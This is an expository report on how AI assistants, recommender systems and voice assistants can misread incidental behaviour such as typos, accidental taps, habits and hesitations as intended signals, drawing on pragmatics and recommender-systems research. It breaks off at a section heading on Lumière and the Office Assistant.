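# When AI assistants mistake incidental behaviour for a signal of intent

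## How behaviour can inform without being a message

People who use software do many incidental things, meaning things they do, or don't do, without intending to tell the system anything. They mistype words, touch the wrong part of a screen, stop to think, or repeat what they did yesterday out of habit. An AI assistant that treats this behaviour as an instruction may do something the person didn't want.

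A man texts "bread and a pint of mild please" to a friend who is already at the supermarket. He meant milk, but d and k are typed with the same finger of opposite hands on a standard keyboard. The friend, who may not even notice the slip, brings milk. Now suppose the man sends the same words to a shopping assistant on his phone. Mild is also a kind of English beer, the shop stocks it, and a can of dark ale arrives with the bread. The assistant understood the word correctly but wrongly assumed that the man had typed the d on purpose.

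### Signals and symptoms

The verb "mean" hides the difference between the two cases, and the philosopher H. P. Grice separated its senses in *Meaning* (1957). One of his examples is that a patient's spots mean measles. It would be contradictory to say that the spots meant measles but the patient did not have measles. Grice called this natural meaning. Three rings on the bell of a bus mean that the bus is full, and they still mean this if the conductor has miscounted. The rings also differ from the spots in that somebody meant something by them. Grice called this non-natural meaning.

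On Grice's account, a person means something by an act when they intend it to produce an effect in an audience, and intend the audience's recognition of that intention to help produce the effect. A man who leaves another's handkerchief at the scene of a murder intends the detective to draw a conclusion, but he has told the detective nothing, because he does not intend his intention to be recognised. Herod, presenting Salome with the head of John the Baptist, wants her to believe that John is dead and to know that he wants her to believe it, but seeing the head is enough to convince her, whether or not she recognises his intention. Similarly, if I show Mr X a photograph of his wife with another man, he will draw his conclusion whether I meant him to see it or left it in his room by accident, but if I draw him a picture of the same scene, he will reach that conclusion only if he thinks I am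 informing him and not doodling.

The photograph test also applies to software. A system need not know what a user intended if its inference would hold even if the user had acted by accident. But if the inference depends on the user having meant to tell the system something, the system needs some reason to think the user did. Inferences from habits are of the first kind. In Grice's example, people who put on a tail coat are usually going to a dance, so an onlooker may have good reason to conclude that a man putting one on is going to a dance, even though he doesn't mean that by putting it on.

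In *Relevance Theory* (2004), the linguist Deirdre Wilson and the cognitive scientist Dan Sperber distinguish an informative intention, to inform an audience of something, from a communicative intention, to inform the audience of that informative intention. In their example, if you happen to notice my empty glass, you may conclude that I might like a drink. I may have left it in your line of vision on purpose, but as long as I hid that purpose, I only exploited your tendency to notice things. If I wave the glass at you, you may conclude that I would like a drink, because my evident effort to get your attention justifies the stronger conclusion. Wilson and Sperber call such behaviour ostensive, and they argue that it leads the audience to presume it is worth the effort of interpreting.

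A person who does not answer a question is presumably unable or unwilling to answer it, and can also stay silent on purpose to communicate this. Both interpretations assume that the person heard the question. A friend across the table can check this by looking, but a program waiting for a reply usually cannot.

In this report, a signal is behaviour that the user intends the system to recognise as conveying something. The psychologist Herbert Clark uses the word similarly in *Using language* (1996), where a signal is a deliberate action by which one person means something for another. He also counts a deliberate failure to act as a signal when both parties expect an action. A symptom is behaviour that is evidence about the user even though the user did not mean it to convey anything. The man's text message was a signal, but the d in it was at most a symptom, perhaps of haste. A symptom is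 also weaker than Grice's natural meaning, since spots that mean measles guarantee measles, while a wrong key does not guarantee that the typist was in a hurry.

The line between behaviour that only informs and behaviour that is a message is not always sharp. In *Beyond Speaker's Meaning*, Sperber and Wilson (2015) drop Grice's requirement that the audience's recognition of the communicator's intention must help produce the intended response, because they see a continuum between showing and meaning. Someone who answers an invitation to play squash by displaying a bandaged leg gives two kinds of evidence that they can't play, the bandage and the act of displaying it. If the leg were in a plaster cast, the cast alone would be almost enough. Software users also show evidence this way when they paste an error message into a chat without adding a question.

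A more basic objection is that intentions may be the wrong basis for explaining meaning. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meaning and Communication* describes two alternatives, one based on the function that expressions serve and the other on the social and normative side of language. On a social view, pressing a button marked "Buy" could count as an order whatever the customer had in mind, much as a raised hand counts as a bid at an auction. That may be the right rule for deciding who owes money, but it doesn't help a system find out what the customer wanted. For that purpose, the distinction between signal and symptom remains the useful one.

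### Literal and pragmatic interpretation

A system interprets words or acts literally when it takes them at face value, without assuming that the person chose them to inform it. It interprets them pragmatically when it assumes that the person did choose them to inform it, and infers from that choice what else the person meant. For example, "Alex ate some of the cookies" is literally true even if Alex ate them all, but most hearers conclude that some are left, because a speaker who knew that none were left would have said "all".

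The rational speech act model turns this reasoning into probabilities. Goodman and Frank (2016), in *Pragmatic Language Interpretation as Probabilistic Inference*, describe a listener who reasons about a speaker, who in turn reasons about a simpler listener. Write *w* for a state of the world and *u* for an utterance. The simple, literal listener starts from the prior probability of each state, discards every state in which the utterance is false, and rescales the rest. The speaker prefers utterances that would lead this literal listener to the truth:

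$$P_{\text{speaker}}(u \mid w) \propto \exp\big(\alpha \log P_{\text{literal}}(w \mid u)\big)$$

The pragmatic listener then works backwards from the utterance with Bayes' rule:

$$P_{\text{pragmatic}}(w \mid u) \propto P_{\text{speaker}}(u \mid w)\,P(w)$$

Many versions also subtract a cost for utterances that are long or awkward to produce.

Degen (2023), in *The Rational Speech Act Framework*, works through the cookie example. Alex is equally likely to have eaten any number of the four cookies, from none to all, and a speaker who knows the number can say "all", "some" or "none". A literal listener who hears "some" assigns 25% probability to each of one, two, three and four. If Alex ate all four, "all" is four times as informative as "some", so with α set to 1 the speaker says "all" 80% of the time and "some" 20% of the time. If Alex ate one, two or three, the speaker can only say "some".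 With these figures, the last formula lowers the probability that Alex ate all four, given "some", from 25% to about 6%.

The parameter α sets how carefully the listener assumes the speaker chooses words. At α = 2 the 6% becomes 2%. At α = 0 the listener assumes the speaker picks words at random, so the listener learns nothing from them and stays at the prior of 20%. The soundness of the pragmatic conclusion therefore depends on how accurate the assumption about the speaker is. Goodman and Frank call the model rational in that listeners assume, perhaps optimistically, that speakers are rational. They treat how rational speakers really are as a separate question, citing a large body of evidence that speakers are error-prone and egocentric, and noting that people produce language under time pressure.

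The model in its standard form also cannot work out that the man who typed "mild" wanted milk. *(RSA)^2* (2025), a paper on figurative language, proves that the pragmatic listener gives zero probability to any reading incompatible with the literal meaning of the words. The result applies equally to typing errors. "Mild" does not literally mean milk, so the listener cannot infer milk from it at any value of α. The listener also needs some account of how people mistype. Goodman and Frank mention work that combines the model with a "noisy channel" approach, in which the listener allows for errors between the words intended and the words received, though the uses they name are sentence fragments and stress.

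Acts, like words, can be interpreted literally or pragmatically. In *Pragmatic Reasoning in Design*, Ying, Van Uitert and colleagues (2026) asked 60 people to place identical-looking keys on trays in small grid-world rooms so that a player could work out which key opened which door. Another 50 people then judged which door each key opened. A literal model of these judges assumes that a key opens a nearby door. A pragmatic model assumes that a helpful designer chose the tray to show which door the key opens. In one room, the key lay on a central tray, equally far from both doors, and the literal model gave each door equal probability. The judges and the pragmatic model both favoured door 2, because a designer who wanted to indicate door 1 would have used a tray further to the left.

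Across all rooms, the pragmatic model's predictions correlated with the judges' ratings at 0.949 and the literal model's at 0.906, a modest gain with overlapping confidence intervals. The gap was much larger for the designers' own placements, at 0.954 against 0.316. But these designers had placed the keys to inform, and the experimenters had told the judges that another person had designed the room to help them. If somebody had merely dropped the key on the central tray while crossing the room, the same reasoning would have produced an unfounded belief about door 2.

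### Charity towards the user

A pragmatic listener assumes that the speaker is sensible, which philosophers call the principle of charity. The principle owes much of its prominence to a problem about translation. In *Word and Object* (1960), W. V. Quine imagined a linguist facing an entirely unknown language. He argued that if the linguist's translation manual has the speakers agreeing to plain contradictions, the manual is more likely to be wrong than the speakers are. Donald Davidson generalised the principle in essays of the 1970s. An interpreter starts out knowing neither what a stranger believes nor what the stranger's words mean, and each is a clue to the other. Interpretation can therefore begin only if the interpreter assumes that the stranger is mostly right and mostly consistent.

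Speakers can still say something other than what they intended. Davidson's principle of charity applies to the whole pattern of a person's words and beliefs, and it leaves room for particular mistakes as long as they are intelligible. He took the title of a later essay, *A Nice Derangement of Epitaphs* (1986), from Sheridan's Mrs Malaprop. Her hearers interpret her charitably by supposing that she has used the wrong words and means "a nice arrangement of epithets".

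Interpreting a software user's behaviour charitably means preferring the reading on which it is both sensible and deliberate, but the most sensible reading may be that the user made a mistake. Suppose a man orders bread, tea and "mild", a kind of beer, for breakfast. He may have chosen the beer deliberately, or he may have wanted milk for his tea and mistyped the last letter. An assistant that assumes every act is deliberate may therefore send something the user didn't want. But an assistant that changes "mild" to "milk" will get the order wrong for a man who does want beer.

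Grice wrote that we are "presumed to intend the normal consequences of our actions", and that we want a good reason before we accept that somebody's words or acts diverge from normal use. But even the person who acted cannot always tell reliably whether the act was deliberate. In Grice's example, a man plans to throw a letter in the dustbin and instead takes it to the post. When he comes to himself with his hand raised, he might say that he never intended to do this, or that he supposes he must have been intending to post it.

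Some evidence suggests that language models interpret people's behaviour too charitably. In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) asked models from 2024 to predict people's choices between two gambles in nearly ten thousand problems. When OpenAI's GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions correlated at 0.94 with always taking the gamble with the higher expected value, while people's real choices correlated at only 0.48. When asked to make the same predictions for monkeys, GPT-4o assumed less rationality and came closer to the humans' actual choices.

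People make a similar assumption about one another. When Liu and colleagues had models infer people's preferences from their choices, GPT-4o's inferences correlated at 0.97 with those of human observers. A human reviewer may therefore find an over-generous reading of a user natural. But the experiment bears only indirectly on typos and stray clicks. Someone who takes the worse gamble has still chosen it, so the gamble results concern how well people choose and don't measure how often they act without choosing.

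### The slip rate

What an act reveals depends on how often people perform it when they do not want what it seems to ask for. That frequency is the slip rate of the act, and it covers habits as well as accidents. Bayes' rule shows where it enters:

$$P(\text{wanted} \mid \text{act}) = \frac{P(\text{act} \mid \text{wanted})\,P(\text{wanted})}{P(\text{act} \mid \text{wanted})\,P(\text{wanted}) + P(\text{act} \mid \text{not wanted})\,P(\text{not wanted})}$$

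The slip rate is the term P(act | not wanted). An invented example shows how much it matters. Suppose that 2% of the visitors to an online shop want a certain item, that 90% of those visitors tap on it, and that 3% of the others tap on it by accident. Of 1,000 visitors, 20 want the item and 18 of them tap. The other 980 don't want it, but about 29 of them tap anyway. So only 18 of about 47 taps, or 38%, come from people who want the item. Most taps are slips, even though the slip rate is low, because so many more people don't want the item than do.

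If the slip rate is set to zero, the second term in the denominator vanishes and the probability that a tap means "wanted" becomes 100%, even if only one visitor in a million wanted the item. A system built on this assumption also has trouble correcting it, because it cannot treat any later evidence as a sign that the tap was an accident. If the customer returns the item, the system can only record a change of mind.

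The calculation is simpler in odds. A tap is 30 times as likely from someone who wants the item as from someone who does not (90% against 3%), so it multiplies the odds that the visitor wants the item by 30, here from 1:49 to 30:49. If the slip rate were 0.3% instead of 3%, 86% of taps would come from visitors who want the item. If the slip rate stayed at 3% but 20% of visitors wanted the item, the figure would be 88%. An assistant should therefore interpret a tap differently on a cramped phone screen than on a large one, and differently for a popular product than for an obscure one.

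The same formula applies to Wilson and Sperber's example of the empty glass. People often have an empty glass in front of them without wanting another drink, so the slip rate is high and the glass supports only the conclusion that someone might want one. Hardly anyone waves an empty glass at a host without wanting something, so a wave supports the stronger conclusion that the person would like a drink. The evident intention to communicate makes innocent explanations less likely. A system that mistakes a symptom for a signal is in effect applying the wave's low slip rate to a glass that is just sitting on the table.

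Over-reading is treating incidental behaviour as a signal, or drawing a stronger conclusion from it than it supports. Under-reading is missing or ignoring something the user meant to convey. Reducing one tends to increase the other. If the invented shop acts on every tap, it over-reads about 29 visitors in 1,000 and under-reads none. If it ignores taps, it over-reads none and under-reads 18. If it waits for a second tap, and second taps follow the same percentages, it over-reads about one visitor and under-reads about two. That is far fewer errors, but every customer has to tap an extra time. The assumption about second taps is also optimistic, because someone whose thumb strayed onto a badly placed button once will probably do it again. The best balance depends on how much harm each error does, and on whether the system can ask or do nothing instead of acting.

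How much harm the error does depends on whether anybody catches it. Between people, somebody usually does. A friend who had doubts in the beer aisle would phone and ask. *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection* (Abbaschian, 2026) draws on earlier research in which speakers began to repair a misunderstanding about once every 1.4 minutes, and on a further finding that people do so less often when they know they are addressing an artificial agent.

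Abbaschian also describes a case in which nobody asks for clarification. A head of state has an AI assistant write to a defence ministry without saying whether to prepare an action or carry it out, and the assistant chooses the more consequential reading. The ministry's own assistant reads the letter as an order, though it could equally be a question. The minister then reads a summary and mistakes its lack of hedging for urgency, when it is only a by-product of summarising.

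## Accidental and habitual clicks in recommender systems and advertising

A recommender system is a program that chooses which films, articles or products a person sees next. It seldom asks people what they want, though some systems collect ratings. Netflix gathered star ratings for films, and people with a TiVo video recorder pressed a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. Such ratings are signals, but many people never rate anything, and some services can't collect ratings. Designers therefore turned to implicit feedback, which is behaviour such as clicks, purchases and viewing time, used in place of stated preferences. It is plentiful and easy to collect because people produce it whenever they use the service.

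To train a model on clicks, designers first convert them into labels. In the simplest scheme, they make a table with a row for every user and a column for every item, with a 1 where the user clicked and a 0 everywhere else. Training then adjusts the model until its scores are close to these labels. The labels don't record how a click came about, so an accidental tap gets the same 1 as a click to buy something the user had long planned to buy.

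### Preference and confidence

Hu, Koren and Volinsky (2008), in *Collaborative Filtering for Implicit Feedback Datasets*, proposed a way to record doubt about these labels. They were building a recommender for a digital television service, using four weeks of data from about 300,000 set-top boxes. They had no ratings, only records of what each box had been tuned to, and they noted that the viewer might have been asleep.

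They split each observation in two. Let *r* be the number of times user *u* watched programme *i*, with fractions for partial viewing. The preference *p* is 1 if *r* is above zero and 0 otherwise. The confidence in that preference is

$$c_{ui} = 1 + \alpha r_{ui}$$

The model describes every user and every programme by a list of numbers, *x* and *y*, whose product is the predicted preference. Training chooses the lists that minimise

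$$\sum_{u,i} c_{ui}\,(p_{ui} - x_u^{T} y_i)^2 + \lambda\Big(\sum_u \lVert x_u\rVert^2 + \sum_i \lVert y_i\rVert^2\Big)$$

where the last term discourages the model from fitting accidents of the data. An α of 40 worked well. With that value, an error about a programme the user watched once costs 41 times as much as an error about one the user never watched, and after two viewings it costs 81 times as much.

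This scheme treats any viewing as evidence of liking, and more viewing as stronger evidence. It treats not watching as weak evidence of dislike, because the viewer may never have heard of the programme. This handles accidents fairly well, since a single event can have many causes but a chance mistake rarely repeats. Habits are a problem because a man who falls asleep in front of the same channel every night produces the repetition that the formula counts as stronger evidence of liking.

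The confidence weights improved predictions of what users watched the following week. Hu and colleagues ranked all programmes for each user and measured the average position of those the user then watched, where 0% is the top of the list and random guessing gives 50%. The full model averaged 8.56%, compared with 10.49% for a similar model without confidence weights, 13.40% for one that tried to predict the raw viewing counts, and 16.46% for recommending the most popular programmes to everyone. But the test counts a watched programme as a success even if the viewer was asleep, so it doesn't check the assumption that people like what they watch.

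### Clicks as comparisons

Measuring how well clicks reflect people's judgement requires observing more than the clicks. In *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback*, Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2005) tracked the eyes of students using Google to answer ten questions, such as where the tallest mountain in New York is. They obtained usable eye recordings from 29 students in the first phase and 16 in the second. In the second phase, some students saw Google's normal results, some saw the top two swapped, and some saw the whole page in reverse order, but none noticed the changes. Separate judges ranked the results by how promising their short descriptions looked.

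The students looked at the first two results almost equally often but clicked on the first far more. Google may simply have put the better result first, so the researchers compared the clicks with judges' preferences. When the judges preferred the second result, students in the normal condition clicked on only the first result five times and on only the second twice. With the top two results swapped, the counts were ten and seven. When the judges preferred the first result, the counts were 19 to 1 in the normal condition and 15 to 1 in the swapped one. The students did respond to quality, but they also favoured whichever result was at the top. Joachims and colleagues attributed this position bias to trust in the search engine.

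The quality of the other results also affected what students clicked. When the results were shown in reverse order, students clicked on ones that the judges rated lower on average. A click therefore doesn't establish that a result is good, since it may only be the best of a poor selection or the first on the list.

Joachims and colleagues proposed reading clicks as comparisons. Suppose somebody clicks on the first, third and fifth of seven results. People mostly read from the top, so this person probably saw the second and fourth results and skipped them. The click on the third suggests that it looked better than the second, and the click on the fifth suggests that it looked better than the second and the fourth. The first click yields no comparison, because there is no result above it to skip. This method also removes much of the position bias, since it uses only cases in which the user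 went against Google's order.

In the first phase, 80.8% of these comparisons agreed with the judges. Chance would give 50%, and two judges agreed with each other 89.5% of the time. Agreement was similar, at 83.0%, when the results were in reverse order. Another rule, that a clicked result is better than the unclicked one just below it, scored 84.1% in the first phase but only 70.0% on reversed pages. The first score overstated the rule's accuracy, because a user who always clicked the top result regardless of relevance would have produced 62.4% agreement.

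The comparison resembles the reasoning behind "some of the cookies", where the listener considers what else the speaker could have said. The searcher isn't speaking to Google, but the inference requires only that they saw the alternatives and chose among them. The click is a reasonably good symptom of a preference. A pragmatic interpretation, on which the user clicked to inform the search engine, would misdescribe why people click without improving the inference.

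### Accidental taps on advertisements

A comparison doesn't help if the user tapped by accident. Accidental taps happen often enough on phones to affect advertising, where advertisers commonly pay for each tap. Nobody asks users whether they meant to tap, so Tolomei, Lalmas and colleagues (2018), in *You Must Have Clicked on this Ad by Mistake!*, measured dwell time, the time between the tap and the user's return to the app or site where the advertisement appeared.

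Companies were already using fixed cut-offs to identify accidental clicks, for instance treating every visit under five seconds as an accident. But a cut-off that suits a tablet may be wrong for a phone, and a slow connection also changes the timing. At Yahoo, Tolomei and colleagues instead fitted a statistical model to each advertisement's dwell times, treating them as a mixture of up to three overlapping groups. In one example, a small group centred on about 1.8 seconds, which the researchers took to be accidental clicks by people who left at once. People in the second group had apparently meant to tap but disliked what they found, and those in the third stayed.

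Across 40 advertisements, visits that led to a purchase or another outcome the advertiser wanted typically lasted about 308 seconds, while other visits lasted about 26. This supports using dwell time to measure a click's value, but it doesn't prove that the shortest visits were accidents. Tolomei and colleagues considered it impossible to obtain a set of clicks reliably labelled as accidental or deliberate.

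Better evidence came later from the same advertising network, by then part of Verizon Media. *Unbiased Filtering Of Accidental Clicks in Verizon Media Native Advertising* (Kaplan et al., 2021) compared two campaigns in the same position on the same site. One attracted 45.5% more clicks per display than the other, but its rate of visits under three seconds was only 6.1% higher. If the shortest visits came from people who were interested and then disappointed, the more attractive advertisement should have produced many more of them. Accidental clicks should depend little on what is advertised, so they would produce this pattern, though two campaigns are a small sample.

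With a three-second limit, 4.17% of all clicks counted as accidental, as did 4.77% of clicks on tablets and 6.37% of clicks on smartphones. These figures may be far too low because the company had dwell times for only 13% of clicks, and the analysis counted all the others as deliberate. Among clicks with a recorded time, about a third fell below the limit. The share of accidental clicks was also higher among people with less experience of the sites. It was 6.37% for those who had seen at most ten of the network's advertisements in the past month and 1.58% for those who had seen more than a thousand.

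One remedy is to delete accidental taps from the training data. Tolomei and colleagues reported that a model trained this way raised the click rate by 3.9% and revenue by 0.2%. But according to Kaplan and colleagues, the network did not adopt the method because, in online experiments, the model predicted too few clicks and won too few auctions.

For example, suppose an advertiser pays $1 per click, and 1,000 displays of its advertisement bring ten clicks, one of them accidental. The advertiser pays for all ten. A model trained on data without accidental clicks is better at predicting what people like, but it predicts only nine clicks, so it values the displays at $9. If a rival advertisement is worth $9.50, the rival wins the auction and the network earns 50 cents less than it could have.

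Kaplan and colleagues trained a second model to estimate the chance of an accidental click from circumstances such as device type, without any information about the advertisement. The main model then received a label of 1 for each deliberate click and, for every other display, the estimated chance of an accidental click instead of 0. In the example, nine displays get a 1 and the remaining 991 get about 0.001 each, or roughly one more click in total. The expected number of clicks stays correct, but a user's accidental click doesn't count as evidence that they liked the advertisement.

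In live use, the new model earned 1.18% more revenue than the old one. The change only keeps accidental taps from being counted as evidence of the user's tastes. Kaplan and colleagues said explicitly that they were not trying to reduce the number of such taps. A badly placed advertisement stays where it is, the user still lands on an unwanted page, and the advertiser still pays.

### Finding bad clicks without asking

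A service can measure dwell time only if it can see when the user comes back. A shop that sells a book, for example, can't measure how long the customer spends reading it. In *Denoising Implicit Feedback for Recommendation*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2020) therefore looked for unwanted clicks and purchases using only the training process.

They first measured the damage on a Norwegian news dataset, where they counted every article visit shorter than ten seconds as noise. These made up 59% of the recorded visits. A model trained on all the visits included 31% of the articles that users later read properly in its top 20 recommendations. The same model trained without the noise included 40%.

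The method depends on the training loss, which measures how badly the model's current prediction fits a label. For a click, the loss is −ln(*ŷ*), where *ŷ* is the predicted probability that the user would click. The loss is about 0.1 if the model gave the click a 90% chance, and about 2.3 if it gave it a 10% chance. Early in training, noisy clicks had clearly higher losses than other clicks, probably because they involve items much like those the user ignores. The difference later disappeared because a large model can memorise individual clicks, including the noisy ones.

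The first version of the method, truncated loss, uses that early difference to discard clicks:

1. Take a batch of recorded clicks, together with an equal number of items that the same users did not click on.
2. Compute the loss for each.
3. Drop the clicks with the highest losses, and update the model on the rest.
4. Increase the share to be dropped, starting from zero and stopping at a fixed ceiling.

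The gradual start gives the model time to learn what is typical before it discards anything. The best ceilings were between 10% and 30%. The second version, reweighted loss, keeps every click but multiplies each one's loss by *ŷ* raised to a small power. With a power of 0.2, a click with a predicted probability of 90% keeps 98% of its weight, and one with a predicted probability of 10% keeps 63%.

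Across three datasets, truncated loss improved three recommenders by 5% to 13% on average, and reweighted loss improved them by 2% to 14%. But when Wang and colleagues checked which book purchases one of the models had dropped, only about 10% were noise, meaning purchases the customer later rated below three stars out of five. That was twice the share expected from dropping purchases at random.

An interaction can have a high loss because the person has unusual tastes. Suppose a woman buys crime novels, as many customers do, and one day buys a beekeeping manual she has wanted for years. Few customers in the data have bought both, so the model gives the purchase a low probability and therefore a high loss. If she had bought the manual by mistake, the loss would be the same. Dropping both kinds of purchase makes the recommendations more conventional and harms the people whose tastes the model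 already predicts worst. Wang and colleagues did find gains among users with few recorded interactions, but those users can still have ordinary tastes, so the result doesn't show that people with unusual tastes benefit.

Later tests also cast doubt on the size of the gains. In *From Entity Reliability to Clean Feedback*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested three recommenders on three datasets. Truncated loss did worse than ordinary training in six of the nine combinations, measured by the share of liked items in the top 50. They suggested that it was discarding difficult but informative examples. Much of the original advantage may also have come from comparing truncated loss with a weak ordinary model. On the book data, the simplest recommender with ordinary training scored 0.061 in the 2020 paper and 0.085 in the 2025 one, while its score with truncated loss only rose from 0.071 to 0.074.

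Liu and colleagues replied to the problem by asking who clicked and on what. They compute the average loss of each user and each item, and then multiply three weights:

$$w_{ui} = w_{\text{click}} \cdot w_u \cdot w_i$$

The method gives a click a high weight if its loss is low compared with all the others, if the user's behaviour is usually easy to predict, and if the item usually attracts the expected people. A surprising purchase by an otherwise predictable customer therefore loses less weight than the same purchase by an erratic one. The method beat ordinary training in all nine combinations. It helps the crime reader who has one book on bees in her history. But somebody whose tastes are unusual throughout has a high average loss, so the method treats that person as unreliable and reduces the weight of everything they do. This would barely affect an average over all users.

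Designers can also use explicit feedback where it exists. In *Learning Robust Recommender from Noisy Implicit Feedback* (2021), Wang, Feng and colleagues extended their method to use ratings, either to guide the model before filtering or to correct it afterwards. A high rating for the beekeeping manual confirms that the customer's interest was real. But most customers never rate it, which is why designers turned to clicks.

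All these methods lack reliable labels for which actions were accidental. A low rating shows that a customer was disappointed, but they may have chosen the book carefully. A short visit can also be intentional, since nine seconds may be enough to read a football score. A method can therefore get better at predicting disappointment without getting better at recognising slips.

Li, Li and colleagues (*ANCHOR*, 2026) tried to create the missing labels. They had a language model play the part of 1,000 users and click for the wrong reasons, including misclicks, passing curiosity, an enticing title, popularity and a high position on the page. A second model learned to tell these invented clicks from the users' real ones, then removed suspicious clicks from the real data. On a dataset of books, a recommender trained on the cleaned data placed 10.8% of the relevant books in its top ten, against 6.7%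 with ordinary training and 7.0% with truncated loss. Truncated loss did beat ordinary training throughout these experiments, though modestly.

The labels are reliable only in the sense that the researchers know which clicks they invented. To simulate a misclick, they told the language model to choose at random from the recommended items. Real misclicks land near something the person was aiming for, and in the Verizon Media data they are more common on some devices than on others. The researchers also labelled the users' real clicks as clean, although the system is meant to find the bad ones among them. Finally, they defined clicks made out of curiosity as noise, so the system learns to treat a person's first click on a new subject as a mistake, even though it may be the start of a lasting interest.

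### Habits

A person who opens an app at every idle moment and scrolls for forty minutes taps what they mean to tap, but may wish afterwards that they had done something else, and would not ask for more of the same. Methods designed to filter out accidental clicks miss this behaviour. The visits are long, so they look deliberate when judged by dwell time. They recur, so confidence weighting gives them more weight. They are also easy to predict, so their training loss is low, and methods that discard high-loss examples keep them.

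Hu and colleagues dealt with one such habit, that television viewers often choose a programme and then leave the set on. They kept the full value of the programme the viewer had tuned in to and reduced the value of those that followed on the same channel. Under their formula, the second programme keeps 88% of its value, the third 50%, the fourth 12% and the fifth 2%. This works because changing the channel is a deliberate act, which distinguishes the programme a viewer chose from those that played afterwards. A feed that loads the next video automatically has no equivalent act between videos.

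In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022), Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan modelled people who click on things they do not endorse. Each user has two sets of preferences, one impulsive and one considered. If the next item appeals to the impulsive preferences, the user consumes it regardless of the considered ones. The considered preferences determine the choice only when the item has no impulsive appeal, but they also determine whether the user visits the platform at all. The platform's sole aim is to make users happy, but it can observe only what they consume.

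In a simplified version with invented numbers, a woman opens a feed to see news from a friend, which is worth 5 points to her. After each item, she continues to another on impulse with probability *q*, and each extra item subtracts 1 point for time she would rather have spent elsewhere. The expected number of extra items is *q*/(1 − *q*).

| *q* | Items per visit | Value of the visit to her |
|---|---|---|
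| 0.5 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 10 | −4 |

As the feed becomes more tempting, the platform sees a user's consumption rise from two items to five and takes this for success. At ten items, visiting is no longer worth it to her and she deletes the app, which the platform couldn't have foreseen from its records. Kleinberg and his co-authors also showed that other changes raise consumption because the content is better, so a platform can't solve the problem by treating all heavy use as bad.

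Habitual clicks are in one respect worse than accidental ones, because they bias the ranking towards whatever people find most tempting to click on impulse. More data of the same kind makes the system more confident without correcting the bias. In the Verizon Media comparison, accidental taps fell on both campaigns at nearly the same rate, so they obscured people's preferences without favouring either campaign.

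The model doesn't estimate how often this happens. Smitha Milli and colleagues measured something close to it in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2025). In February 2023 they asked 806 Twitter users about tweets that Twitter's ranking had selected for them, largely by predicting likes, replies and other engagement, and about the most recent tweets from accounts they followed. Among political tweets, 62% of those the ranking chose expressed anger, compared with 52% of the most recent ones, and 46% expressed hostility towards the other political side, compared with 38%.

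Users slightly preferred the ranking's selection overall, so engagement was of some use as a guide, but they did not prefer its selection of political tweets. People were evidently responding to posts they would not have asked to see, although survey respondents may also give the more respectable answer. Ranking by stated preferences avoids the problem of habit, and when Milli and colleagues re-ranked the tweets this way, anger and hostility fell, but the new order risked showing people less from the other political side.

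### Counting clicks and attributing intent

These systems may not seem to misunderstand anybody, since nothing in the formula of Hu and colleagues represents what a viewer meant. The model adjusts its numbers to fit patterns in what people watched, such as viewers of one programme tending to watch another. It doesn't interpret behaviour either literally or pragmatically. If anything, it correctly treats every click as a symptom.

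Designers read too much into clicks when they label each one a preference, as if none were accidental, and judge the system by how many more clicks it brings. A shopping assistant that wrongly infers that a man wants dark ale has attributed an intention to him, while a recommender that counts his stray tap has not, but he sees advertisements for beer in either case.

Those advertisements then produce new data. If beer moves to the top of his page, its position alone will bring it more clicks, and the next round of training will count these as further evidence. His page can fill with beer advertisements even though he has never said that he likes beer and no part of the system represents him as liking it. Wang and colleagues warned in 2021 that a recommender trained on unwanted clicks is likely to cause more of them.

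## Pauses, hesitations and overheard speech in help systems and voice assistants

A voice assistant has about a second to decide whether a silence means that the speaker has finished or is only looking for a word, whereas a recommender system can collect weeks of clicks before it acts on them. Speakers often fill these pauses with "um" or "uh", and psycholinguists disagree about whether they do so to tell the listener something.

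### "Um" as a signal or a symptom

Clark and Fox Tree (2002), in *Using uh and um in spontaneous speaking*, argued that "uh" and "um" are English words, and that speakers use "uh" to announce a short delay and "um" a longer one. The rival view is that the sounds are only symptoms of trouble in finding a word or planning a sentence.

Clark and Fox Tree's main evidence came from 50 recorded conversations among British adults. Speakers delayed further after "um" 61% of the time and after "uh" 29% of the time. They also cited an earlier experiment in which students answered 40 test questions aloud. The students took 8.8 seconds when they began with "um", 2.7 when they began with "uh" and 2.2 when they used neither, so they seemed to know roughly how long the answer would take. "Um" also preceded more pauses than "uh" in answering machine messages, where nobody could interrupt, so speakers can't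 be using the sounds only to keep their turn.

These figures also fit the symptom account, since serious difficulty might produce "um" and slight difficulty "uh" without any intention to inform. Clark and Fox Tree replied that speakers can control the sounds, but people can also suppress a cough. Daniel O'Connell and Sabine Kowal, in *Uh and Um Revisited* (2005), objected that coders had judged the delays in the conversations by ear. O'Connell and Kowal measured the pauses in broadcast interviews with Hillary Clinton and found that silence usually did not follow either sound.

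If people say "um" for the listener's benefit, they should say it more often when they have a listener. Finlayson examined this in a doctoral thesis and, with Martin Corley, in *Disfluency in Dialogue* (2012). Their participants named pictures alone or with a partner. With a partner, they adapted their choice of names to what the other person had said, but hesitated no more than when alone. This counts against the simplest version of the view that "um" is a signal to the listener, although people might learn the habit in conversation and keep it when alone, much as many people gesture on the telephone.

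A delay in speech seems to help listeners even when the speaker doesn't intend it as a signal. In *Why Um Helps Auditory Word Recognition*, Corley and Hartsuiker (2011) asked people to press a button for whichever of two pictures a recorded voice named. People responded faster when a delay came before the name, and it made no difference whether the delay was filled by an "um", silence or an artificial tone.

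Much of the dispute doesn't matter for a voice assistant. "Um" passes Grice's photograph test, because it shows that the speaker is still busy whether or not they meant to announce it. An assistant can therefore wait after an "um" without attributing any intention to the user. Deciding what else to do is harder. In one of Clark and Fox Tree's examples, a woman at the end of an interview says "and now I have to see the uh", and the interviewer finishes the sentence for her. Other speakers use the same sound to keep their turn while they think. "Um" is fairly good evidence that somebody is having difficulty, but it is little help in telling whether they want assistance.

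### Lumière and the Office Assistant

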